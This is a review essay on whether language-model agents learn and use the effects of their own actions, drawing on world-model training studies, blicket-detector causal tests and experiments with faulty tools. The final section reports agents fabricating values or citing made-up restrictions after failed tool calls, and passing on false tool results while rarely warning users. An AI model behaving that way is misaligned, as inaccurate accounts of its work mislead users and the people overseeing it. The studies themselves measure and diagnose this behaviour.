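A model can spend much of this training learning to reproduce exact wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method, RWML, that scores predictions by their meaning instead. The model reasons about an action and writes the observation it expects. An embedding model then turns the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers, which are close together if the texts have similar meanings. The prediction scores 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

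RWML uses an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of predictions for the same action and each one is compared with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight predictions earn a point, those two each have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six each have one of about −0.6. Training makes predictions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

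RWML raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld without ever rewarding it for completing a task. Training on the same data to reproduce the exact text lowered the rate to 2.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success reached 87.9% after RWML and 81.0% without it. A control that rewarded the model only for using the right format reached 15.1%, and the researchers concluded that RWML's gains came from learning about the environment. However, this control doesn't show whether what the model learned had to be true to produce these gains.

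### An audit with false results and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training Qwen2.5-7B in three ways that differed only in the reward. The first version followed RWML and rewarded predictions that matched the true next observation. The second shuffled the real observations among the training examples, so the model could be rewarded for predicting an empty drawer after an action that heated an apple. The third used a coin flip to decide each reward, regardless of what the model wrote.

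Another language model then judged the trained models' predictions for 1,200 actions that were not in the training data. Each trained model also attempted every task 64 times. In ALFWorld, the researchers tested the models both with prompts that listed the possible actions at each step and with prompts that gave only the format of the commands.

| Training in ALFWorld | Correct predictions | Success per attempt, with list | Solved at least once in 64, with list | Success per attempt, no list | Solved at least once in 64, no list |
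|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, training on true observations raised success per attempt by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 points, or 89% as much, although it made the model's predictions much worse than before. Training on coin flips gave 73% of the gain from true observations, but it also made the predictions somewhat more accurate, so the mismatched observations are the clearer test of whether an agent needs correct predictions to act better.

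Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two trained models. About 65% of its steps failed to execute an action, for example because the command was badly formed or impossible at that point, compared with 50% for the model trained on mismatched observations. Training on what commands really return evidently didn't help the model write commands that worked.

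The result was similar but much weaker in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment with elementary science tasks. Predictions were correct 71.7% of the time after training on true observations and 10.1% after training on mismatched ones, but the models succeeded in 1.65% and 1.14% of attempts, respectively. The model trained on true observations solved 11.5% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on mismatched observations and 16.0% for the one trained on coin flips. The differences between the trained models amount to only a few tasks because success was so rare.

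Che and colleagues also randomly shuffled the scores within each group of predictions in both the true and mismatched versions. In the true version, shuffling lowered ALFWorld success with the list from 37.3% to 28.4%, which still preserved about two-thirds of the original gain. In the mismatched version, it raised prediction accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6% but lowered success from 34.6% to 31.7%.

In these controls, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the gain from this kind of training remains when the feedback about effects is false or random, so most of the gain doesn't come from knowing the effects of actions better. The result also holds for a method other than GRPO, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that was given the next observation. ALFWorld success with the list was 29.3% when that observation was true and 26.7% when it was mismatched.

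The training also changed the agents' behavior in other ways. With the list, the untrained model took no executable action in 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the three GRPO-trained models. Repeated cycles of the same observations and actions fell from 25% of steps to 2% or 3%. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often in their reasoning. An agent that wastes fewer steps can complete more tasks without learning anything new about the effects of its actions.

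It is unclear why random rewards should have this effect, and the result is hard to reconcile with the control in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, where a reward for format alone barely helped the same model. The results may differ because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Once every prediction has the right format, all the format rewards are equal and the model stops changing, whereas random rewards keep differing. The two studies also collected their training data from different models, so nobody yet knows whether the type of reward or the source of the data mattered.

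### Different predictions, similar actions

The audit also compared the models at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld runs. At each point, Che and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured the true next observation over a false one by subtracting the false observation's log probability from the true one's. The difference was on average 9.19 larger for the model trained on true observations than for the one trained on mismatched ones, which means its typical odds in favour of the true observation were about 9,800 (e^9.19) times as high.

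The researchers then had each model reason and then choose an action 64 times at the same points, and measured how much the models' choices overlapped. If one model deletes the cache 70% of the time and opens a configuration file 30% of the time, and another does so 60% and 40% of the time, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The three GRPO-trained models chose actions more like one another's than like the untrained model's. So models with very different expectations about results made similar choices.

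In one run, the model trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple. It was holding the apple in front of an open microwave, and wrote that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't inside. It considered the stove, decided to try the microwave just in case, and heated the apple successfully. Its choice fits better with knowing that microwaves heat apples than with believing its written forecast.

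Despite these results, the untrained agent may still use what it already knows about its actions. The researchers trained and tested each model's predictions with a prompt that describes it as a world model. They tested its actions with a prompt that describes it as an expert agent and asks it to reason but not to forecast. Training on mismatched observations may have taught the model to write unrelated results in response to the first prompt without changing what it uses to answer the second. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change what the model expects while it is choosing an action.

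The audit also doesn't show that larger models behave the same way. Its text experiments used one small model from 2024, which almost never succeeded without a list of actions. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer service requests, the RWML researchers found that Qwen2.5-7B struggled to turn what it had learned into better actions, while two newer models gained substantially. Che and colleagues themselves cite a controlled Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues, in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

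### Training on what the agent is unsure about

Much of what an agent observes may not matter for its next decision. A model can learn to predict every line of a build log without learning whether the tool has a second cache. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model's uncertainty determine what it learns, a method they call agent-authored world modeling.

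In each situation, the model writes three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action. A search program finds relevant steps in recordings of other runs. A larger model uses this evidence to correct the beliefs and answer the questions where it can, and the agent learns to write the resulting text when it sees the situation. This text may explain what must be true before an action will work, and it isn't tied to one action as a next-observation prediction is.

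| Training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, before reinforcement learning | ALFWorld, after | WebShop, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction training | 12.0% | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Next observations | 3.1% | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| Agent-authored targets | 24.7% | 83.1% | 73.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, every version also learned from 32 expert runs. Next-observation training hurt performance at that stage, although it had helped in all the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. Perhaps 32 runs were too few to turn a model trained to write observations back into one that chooses actions.

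The evidence from other runs seems to have mattered. Before reinforcement learning, ALFWorld success fell from 24.7% to 19.3% when Cai and colleagues left out the search, and to 18.0% when they left out the model's beliefs and questions. It was only 14.8% with explanations that a larger model wrote without evidence about results. But people who checked a small sample found that the evidence supported only 70% of the answers. None of these comparisons trained the agent on false answers to its questions, a test the audit would suggest, so part of the gain may come from learning to ask useful questions.

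### Making predictions part of the decision

Another approach is to require a model to predict a result before it acts. In *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a model that designs molecules must predict each molecule's properties before submitting it for evaluation. The model's reward depends on both the molecule's quality and the prediction's accuracy. The system found better molecules than six other search methods, but those methods differ from it in many ways. The reward also favors molecules whose properties are easy to predict.

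Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of prediction more directly. At each step in ALFWorld, a model with 4 billion parameters proposed four actions. A separately trained critic model estimated the chance of completing the task from the situation each action would lead to, and software executed the action with the highest estimate. The acting model and the critic stayed the same throughout. The agent succeeded 56.9% of the time when the software instead chose the action proposed most often, 61.7% when an untrained model predicted the results of the actions, 66.4% when a trained model predicted them, and 70.4% when the critic used the real results.

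Better predictions led to better choices here because the predictions determined which action the agent took. Much of the benefit came from finding new objects. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the real results, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. The trained predictor was exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects.

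The researchers then trained the acting model on the comparisons, making the action with the best predicted result more likely at 8,042 decision points. Acting without the predictor or the critic, the model improved from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training on the most frequently proposed action left it at 56.9%. Both training runs used the same situations and proposed actions, so the improvement came from the predicted results and the critic's estimates.

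The full method, WM-PPO, repeats this during reinforcement learning. If the predicted results favour one of the four sampled actions, that action gets an extra advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. WM-PPO scales these numbers down or ignores them if similar comparisons have recently been unreliable, which it checks by playing out some alternative actions to the end. With a similar number of real steps, WM-PPO reached a success rate of 87.5% on ALFWorld and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

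Worse predictions also lowered success during this training. In a simpler version of WM-PPO, stopping the predictor from learning further lowered success from 88.4% to 76.3% on ALFWorld and from 47.2% to 38.7% on ScienceWorld, though the researchers tried this in only one run per environment. An acting model trained to predict observations, without using the predictions to compare actions, reached 85.4% on ALFWorld but only 35.6% on ScienceWorld. This agrees with the audit's finding that learning to predict isn't enough by itself to make an agent act better.

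But a model may learn to prefer the better action without learning what the action does. Gao and colleagues also tested a version that estimated how good each action was without predicting its result. It scored 84.4% on ALFWorld and 46.1% on ScienceWorld, close to the 88.4% and 47.2% of the simpler version with predictions.

Even an agent trained with WM-PPO may not have learned what its actions do. Its predictor, critic and acting model start from the same base model, but each learns its own set of added weights, and only the acting model remains after training. The predictions guided the acting model's training, but it may not predict anything when it chooses an action. An agent has an instrumental belief only if its prediction guides its own choice, and we can't tell from these success rates whether that happens.

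## Tests of whether agents tell what they caused from what merely followed

A coding agent may know that deleting a cache slows the next build because people have written about caches for decades. If an experimenter has just invented a machine, an agent has to find out how it works by trying things. Since 2000, psychologists have used a machine of this kind, the blicket detector, to study causal learning in young children. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them together.

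### Finding out what switches on a machine

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this task into a text game. The agent reads that there is a machine and four or eight numbered objects, two of which are blickets. At each of up to 32 steps, it can put one object on the machine or take one off, and then reads whether the light is on. Afterwards, with the whole record in its context, it has to say whether each object is a blicket.

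The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with conjunctive rules than with disjunctive ones. With eight objects there are 512 possible explanations, since there are 256 possible sets of blickets and two rules. On average, GPT-4o's actions left one or two of these explanations when the rule was disjunctive and about 40 when it was conjunctive. With the conjunctive rule, a program that moved objects at random left about 64, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, left about 65.

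Poor exploration explained only some of the models' errors. GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models records from a program that always chose the most informative action. The models' answers about conjunctive rules improved, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score.

DeepSeek-R1 still made mistakes with less informative records. In one case, objects 5 and 7 were blickets and the rule was conjunctive, so the light came on only when both were on the machine. The agent had added objects 1 to 7 one at a time, and the light came on when it added object 7. The light went out when the agent removed object 7 and came back on when it returned it. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that object 7 was enough by itself and that object 5 wasn't a blicket, although object 5 had been on the machine every time the light was on. A coding agent could make the same mistake if it corrected a setting, then deleted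 the cache, and credited only the deletion for a clean build that needed both.

The program that chose the most informative actions solved both kinds of rule in a similar number of steps, so conjunctive rules aren't harder in themselves. A smaller, invented example suggests why they may be harder for the models. Suppose a learner knows that exactly two of four objects are blickets. With six possible pairs and two possible rules, there are 12 explanations. If the learner puts object A on an empty machine, the light comes on under only three of them, the disjunctive ones in which A is a blicket. Seeing the light therefore gives log₂(12/3) = 2 bits of information, and seeing no light gives log₂(12/9), or about 0.4 bits. Under a conjunctive rule, a single object never turns on the light, so the learner finds out little by testing objects one at a time. But if the learner starts with all four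 objects on the machine and removes A, the light goes out under only three explanations, the conjunctive ones in which A is a blicket. An agent that always starts from an empty machine is therefore using a method that suits disjunctive rules.

Human adults have a similar bias. In one experiment, the models read about a machine that clearly followed a conjunctive rule, and then about tests of new objects on the same machine, with results that fitted either rule. Four-year-olds tend to apply the conjunctive rule to the new objects, whereas adults and most of the models tended to assume a disjunctive one. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this bias from text that adults wrote. But *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than 20 models on causal judgements about two possible causes of one effect, and most of them didn't make typical human errors, such as failing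 to lower their estimate of one cause enough after learning that the other was present. The source of the bias in the blicket task is therefore uncertain.

GX-Chen and colleagues removed much of the bias by having the models list many different explanations, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. When the list was long enough, the models did as well with conjunctive rules as with disjunctive ones. They could evidently use the evidence once they had the right explanations to consider.

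### Newer models and rules that change

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 102 adults a version with four objects. Each participant had to name both the objects and the rule.

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
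| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |
| Adults | 67% | 94% |

Samiei and colleagues report that even strong models generally score below the top human performers on conjunctive rules. However, they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and in the conjunctive trials it solved, it used about as many tests as successful adults (10.4 compared with 11.2). Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the low scores in the table are weak evidence of what current models can do.

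Telling the agent about the two rules in advance seems to help. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about them, and it solved every ordinary trial. They also changed the rule during the task without telling the agent. Objects A and B together turned on the light the first three times, and after that only object C did. This change resembles Heyes and Dickinson's contingency test for belief in animals.

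Sonnet 4.5 usually adjusted to the rule change. In 81 of 110 runs it continued long enough to see evidence of the change, and in 79 of those it named the new rule correctly. In another 12 runs it answered immediately after the third light, before it had seen any sign that the rule had changed. Those answers were wrong, but they don't show that it reasoned badly.

The agent did worse when the new rule required three particular objects out of five. It was right in 22 of the 30 runs in which it saw evidence of the change, and in the other eight it named all five objects. Putting all five on the machine does turn on the light, so this answer correctly predicts the result of that action, but it includes two objects that contribute nothing. Alderete and colleagues then gave the agent stages to work through, from testing single objects to testing combinations and checking its conclusions, and it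 was right in 31 of 33 such runs.

Sonnet 4.5 also made mistakes when effects were unreliable, solving 76.7% of the trials in which the correct pair of objects turned on the light only 70% of the time. A correct pair fails three times in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a few repeated tests would usually distinguish it from a pair that never works. A coding agent faces the same difficulty with a test suite that sometimes fails for no apparent reason.

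These results are good evidence that some language model agents can track the difference their actions make, at least within one session and when the task is to find causes. An agent whose job is to fix a build may never compare what happens with and without each change. The blicket task also makes it easy for the agent to recognise its own effects, because nobody else touches the machine.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

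A language model is trained on descriptions of many experiments without carrying any out. Lampinen and colleagues argued in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that such a model can still learn how to experiment. It can learn a general strategy from examples of others intervening, then use that strategy to discover new facts once it can act for itself. Explanations in the training data helped. This doesn't conflict with the limits on learning causes from passive records, because the model learns from the records how to investigate a new machine and must still act to discover what the machine does.

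Lampinen and colleagues made several simplifying assumptions and left open whether the result would hold without them. They also expected models that practise acting to develop more robust strategies than models that only watch. The later blicket results fit the claim that language models can experiment, but they don't show where the ability came from, since developers also train models such as GPT-5 by reinforcement learning.

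Choosing tests seems to help people find causes only if they see the results of those tests. Samiei and colleagues compared the adults who chose their own tests with two other groups of 102. One group only watched another person's tests and their results. The other proposed tests but received the results of someone else's. When the rule was conjunctive, 69% of those who chose and ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who received someone else's results.

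Samiei and colleagues didn't try this third arrangement with language models. A model that did equally well with matching and mismatched results couldn't be learning from the effects of its own tests. The comparison would be interesting because Che and colleagues found that a small model improved at household tasks almost as much when its training paired actions with the wrong results as when it paired them with the right ones. The outcome is hard to guess, though, because that study changed the model's weights, while the blicket task tests what an already trained model learns from its context.

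### Separating one's own effects from other changes

Animals face a version of this problem whenever they move. The biologist Erich von Holst gave the example of a hand on a branch. The same receptors in our skin and joints respond whether we shake the branch or the wind does. He called the input caused by our own movement reafference and the input caused by something outside us exafference.

Biologists call the brain's copy of a motor command an efference copy or corollary discharge. The usual explanation is that the brain uses this copy to predict what the movement will feel or look like, then subtracts the prediction from the sensory input and attributes the remainder to the outside world.

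*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes an early experiment on flies. When a striped cylinder rotates around a fly, the fly turns to steady itself. When the fly turns on its own inside a stationary cylinder, the stripes move across its eyes in much the same way, but it doesn't try to correct the movement. The experimenters then twisted the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. The motion the fly predicted from its own turn was now in the wrong direction, so the prediction added to what the fly saw instead of cancelling it. When the fly moved by itself, it overcorrected and began to spin.

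Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, suggest that such mechanisms may contribute to people's sense of control over their actions. When these mechanisms go wrong, people may fail to recognise their own part in an outcome, or take credit for events they didn't cause. Pezzulo and colleagues say that such biological principles aren't central to current generative AI development, and that nobody yet knows which of them an artificial agent would need.

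An agent that learns to predict what it will observe sees the effects of its own actions only when they are mixed with the effects of everything else. Wilkins and Stathis give the example of a walking robot that learned to predict its own movements by training on flat ground. Its predictions included the pull of gravity, as though the robot caused it. This was not a problem on Earth, but the robot would fall over on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

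They propose that the agent should compare each action with doing nothing:

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

Here x is what the agent observes now, X′(a) is what it would observe next after action a, X′(∅) is what it would observe next after doing nothing, and E is the average over possible results. The difference, δ, is the agent's own effect. This is the same subtraction as in contingency, applied to everything the agent observes in one particular situation. In the video game Freeway, where the agent is a chicken crossing a road, the method separated the chicken's movement from the cars' movement.

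The method makes two assumptions that often fail for a coding agent. It covers only the next observation, so it assumes that an action's effects appear there, but a deleted cache may slow a build ten minutes later. It also assumes that the rest of the world would change in the same way whatever the agent did. But a colleague who notices the missing cache may restore it, in which case the agent has caused a change through someone else. Wilkins and Stathis leave delayed effects for future work.

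A language model agent has something like an efference copy, because its context records each command it issued and usually marks the command as the agent's own. But the context doesn't include a prediction of the command's result. Suppose the agent edits three files and then lists every changed file in the project. The list contains four files, because a formatting program rewrote another one in the background. To attribute the changes correctly, the agent has to compare the list with what it did, or wait a minute without editing anything and see what changes. None of the experiments described so far requires a language model agent to say whether it, a user, another agent or a background process made such a change.

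### Which entity is the self

If an agent says "I changed three of these files", the word "I" could refer to the neural network, to the character whose words the network writes, or to the whole system, including its harness and tools. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it can. If the agent's attempt to delete the cache fails and the harness automatically retries and succeeds, the whole system deleted the cache, although the network issued the command only once. If two agents on the same project use the same network, that network wrote the commands for both agents' edits, although the character in each transcript made only its own. A developer can also switch to another network halfway through a job, and the new one will continue the transcript as the same "I".

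Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model can represent the agent who probably produced a text, including that agent's beliefs and goals, because this helps it predict what comes next. On this view, the forecast "the next build will be slower" may express what the model takes the writer to believe. If the earlier text suggests a confused beginner, the model may write a wrong forecast even though its activations carry the correct one. The belief would then belong to a character, as in a novel, but one whose commands are carried out by software. An experimenter could change only the writer's apparent expertise and check whether the time limits it set changed along with the forecasts. If they did, the character's beliefs would be guiding the action.

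In a newer argument, the model is treated as a predictor of its own behavior. Because software carries out the commands the model writes, the model can make some of its predictions come true. We can define an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I will delete the cache" fits this definition if predicting that it will write the command leads the model to write it. The prediction "the sun will rise" is not an action, because the sun rises whatever the model predicts.

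Under this definition, if expecting a slow build leads the agent to delete the cache, the belief "the next build will be slow" also counts as an action, because it helps to make itself true. Supporters of the view therefore need a further rule to separate what the agent does from what results. They could count only a small set of beliefs that control the others as actions, but that seems to bring cause and effect back into the definition.

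On this second view, a correct prediction expresses what the predictor believes, and the predictor needs its tools to make the prediction true. This also makes accuracy harder to interpret, because an agent that predicts that its code will build without errors, and then works until it does, will usually be right whether or not it knew which of its steps mattered.

### A proposed test with a regenerated file

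The following test is a proposed design with invented numbers. An agent looks after a web page that a background program generates from the latest data. In each one-minute round, the agent either deletes the page or leaves it alone, then checks whether a new version has appeared. A new version adds 5 points to the agent's score. A deletion subtracts 1 point, because visitors get an error until the page returns. The agent can't inspect the background program, which fails to write a page 10% of the times it should.

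The program follows one of three rules:

| The program writes a new page | P(new page given deletion) | P(new page given no deletion) | Contingency | Average points for deleting | Average points for leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the agent deletes the old one | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Every minute, whatever the agent does | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Only if the agent leaves the old one alone | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 | 4.5 |

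An agent that tracks only sequences sees a new page after 90% of deletions, whether deletion works or the program runs every minute, so it keeps deleting in both cases. An agent that tracks causes also checks what happens without a deletion by leaving the page alone for a few rounds. If two such rounds pass without a new page, it can be fairly confident that the program isn't running every minute, because the program would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. It should end up deleting the page only when deletion works.

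The timing is another clue. If the program runs once a minute and the agent deletes the page at random moments, the wait for a new page varies from 0 to 60 seconds and averages about 30. If the program responds to the deletion, the wait should be about the same each time. A careful agent could notice the difference without ever leaving the page alone.

The experimenter then switches, without warning, from the program that runs every minute to the one that runs only if the agent leaves the page alone. An agent that has been deleting the page now gets no new pages, and should stop. Its behavior after stopping is more informative, because an agent that tracks causes keeps leaving the page alone as new versions arrive, while one whose deletions depend only on expecting a new page may start deleting again as soon as the pages return, like the pigeon that resumed pecking when its food came back.

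An agent could still pass by repeating whichever choice had earned more points. To rule this out, the experimenter changes the goal by having the user say that the latest data are confidential and no new page should appear. If the program runs only when the page is left alone, an agent that knows this should start deleting immediately, although deletion has never earned it any points. If deletion triggers the program, the agent should stop deleting. If the program runs every minute, the agent should tell the user that neither choice will help. An agent that had learned only which choice earned more points would need new trials to learn what to do.

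With a second agent, we can also test whether an agent takes credit for results that another agent caused. The earlier program, which runs only after a deletion, now responds to either agent. In ten rounds only the first agent deletes the page, in ten only the second does, and in ten neither does. If nine new pages appear in each of the first two sets of rounds and none in the third, the first agent caused nine. When we ask how many it caused, it will say 18 if it takes credit for every page that follows a deletion.

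The experimenter can also swap the names on the two agents' commands in the context. If the first agent then claims the nine pages that the second agent caused, it identifies its actions by their labels. That may be all a language model can do, since its context is its only record of earlier steps. If the same network runs both agents, the right answer depends on whether "you" in the question refers to the character in the first transcript, which caused nine of the pages, or to the network, which wrote the commands behind all 18.

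## How agents respond when a tool returns something unexpected

The coding agent writes that the next build will be slower, deletes the cache file and runs the build, but this time the log shows that it took the usual twenty seconds. If the agent believed that the deletion would slow the build, the result should surprise it. It might check whether the file is gone or look for a second cache. If it carries on as usual, we have some reason to doubt that it expected a slower build. Researchers have made tools return errors, wrong values and incomplete data to see whether agents notice.

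### Faults in actions and faults in information

A tool call can go wrong without an error message, whether it changes something, such as a deletion or a flight booking, or only requests information, such as a web search. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for an action that takes effect on the wrong target without warning. For example, an agent asks a tool to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose contents have just shifted by one line. The tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. An agent that knows what its edit should have done can find the mistake by rereading the file.

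A wrong search result tests an agent's knowledge of the world rather than its beliefs about the effects of its actions. For example, if a search names a former German chancellor as the current one, the agent may notice because it knows who the chancellor is. Only a fault in an action directly tests the agent's beliefs about its own effects, and most of the experiments so far have put the faults in information. They are still useful here, because an agent that never compares results with expectations would miss failed actions too.

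### Explicit errors and plausible results

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading service and a travel-booking service. In most trials, software interfered with one tool call. In some of these, the agent received an error because the call had timed out, the tool had disappeared or a parameter had a new name. In others, the call worked but the software altered the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another language model, which wasn't told about the fault, judged from what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

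| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout error | 91.6% |
| Error for a missing tool | 91.2% |
| Error for a renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

An agent can respond to an error message without having expected any particular result, but to notice a wrong value it needs some idea of what the value should be. It might know, for instance, that a car can't hold more fuel than its tank does. The agents reported problems with wrong values 32 percentage points more often than with correct ones, so they evidently had some expectations of this kind. The 41% of wrong values they missed are harder to interpret. A share price that is 30% too high looks normal to an agent that has never seen the price before, so we can't conclude much about the agent when it misses the error.

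Kraishan's software altered only what the tool reported, and the call still changed the environment as it normally would. If an agent booked a flight and received a confirmation with the wrong price, the booking still went through correctly. This is the reverse of a silent failure, in which the tool reports success but the action has no effect.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, but gave it a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool returned the status "error", the model always reported the failure honestly under their main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses either stated a value anyway or cited a restriction that didn't exist.

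The model could recognise these failures when it had to. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Across all types of failure, the share of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kraishan gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a similar instruction, to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of the altered values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The instruction may have helped only in the first study because a redacted balance is obviously unusable, while a plausible wrong number looks wrong only to a reader who expected a different one.

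### Why an agent might accept a wrong result

An agent that accepts a wrong result may have formed no expectation, may have had one too vague to conflict with the result, or may have had a clear one but trusted the tool more. Only an agent with no expectation clearly lacks a belief about what the call would return.

Agents ignore some surprising observations. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put a file with the complete solution in the agent's working directory. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was larger in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing emails. The model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs but used it in only 0.5%.

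A language model that read the agents' reasoning found no case in which they suspected a trap. In half of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution file but didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the file. In most of the others, it mentioned the file but made no plan to open it. When the researchers showed the agent a message as it found the file, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant, the share of runs in which it used the file rose from 37% to 53%.

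Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents are "open-loop sequence generators", which use the environment to fetch information they expect but not to revise their strategy. That seems too strong. Kraishan's agents responded to more than 90% of explicit errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually changed its answer when the rule for the blicket machine changed. In Engländer and colleagues' experiment, finding a solution file also doesn't contradict what the agent expected its command to do, because an agent lists a directory to find out what is there. The experiment is better evidence that agents overlook useful information than that they lack expectations about their actions.

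*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of these runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a wrong or unsupported answer. This happened more often when the tool returned only part of the data (38.3% of runs) than when the system denied permission to read a file (15.3%). After a denial, the agent admitted that it had no result in 78.1% of runs.

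In one run, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. Kaynar and colleagues count this as a fabrication, but the agent had only added up the rows it received, without realising that others were missing. An agent that doesn't know how many rows to expect can't tell from the data alone that some are missing. Instructing agents never to make up values reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't help when the data were incomplete, as we should expect if the agents didn't know that anything was wrong.

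An agent with a vague expectation should catch large errors more often than small ones. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, which tested 14 models with a web search tool, a code executor and a second language model that summarised documents. They altered the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer, then measured how often the agent repeated the false content. When the false content was plausible, agents repeated it an average of 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code.

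The agents repeated false results less often when the results were less plausible. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. In the arithmetic problems, where they used the code executor, they repeated 35.5% of results that were wrong by a factor of up to two, and 24.5% of those that were wrong by more. So the agents expected a certain kind of answer, and often one of roughly the right size. Newer and larger models had the same weakness, with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 each repeating about half of the plausible false search results.

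### When an agent knows the right answer and trusts the tool

Vague expectations can't explain every mistake, because agents also abandoned correct answers. On questions that a model had answered correctly without tools, it repeated the tool's plausible but false result 56.4% of the time with web search and 33.5% with the code executor.

Yang and colleagues examined reasoning traces from arithmetic runs in which two Qwen reasoning models had adopted a wrong number. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs, and in 64% to 73% they wrote down the right number before giving the wrong one. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results warned the user. GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning. An agent's activations may register a conflict that the agent doesn't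 mention, since probes on three models distinguished correct code outputs from altered ones almost perfectly.

Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. This looks like trust in the tool, although the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use. For search results, the source made little difference.

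Trusting the tool may be reasonable. Suppose a model gets 85% of a certain kind of problem right by itself, and expects the code executor to be right 99% of the time. They disagree, and we leave aside cases in which both are wrong. The probability that the tool is right is then

(0.15 × 0.99) / (0.15 × 0.99 + 0.85 × 0.01) ≈ 0.95

A model that adopts the tool's number here is weighing its own expectation against better evidence, like a person who adds up a bill, gets a different total from a calculator, and believes the calculator. For an easy sum that the model gets right 99.9% of the time, the same calculation gives the tool only a 9% chance of being right, so the model should keep its own answer or run the tool again. Even when the tool has a 95% chance of being right, it is sensible to mention the disagreement to the user.

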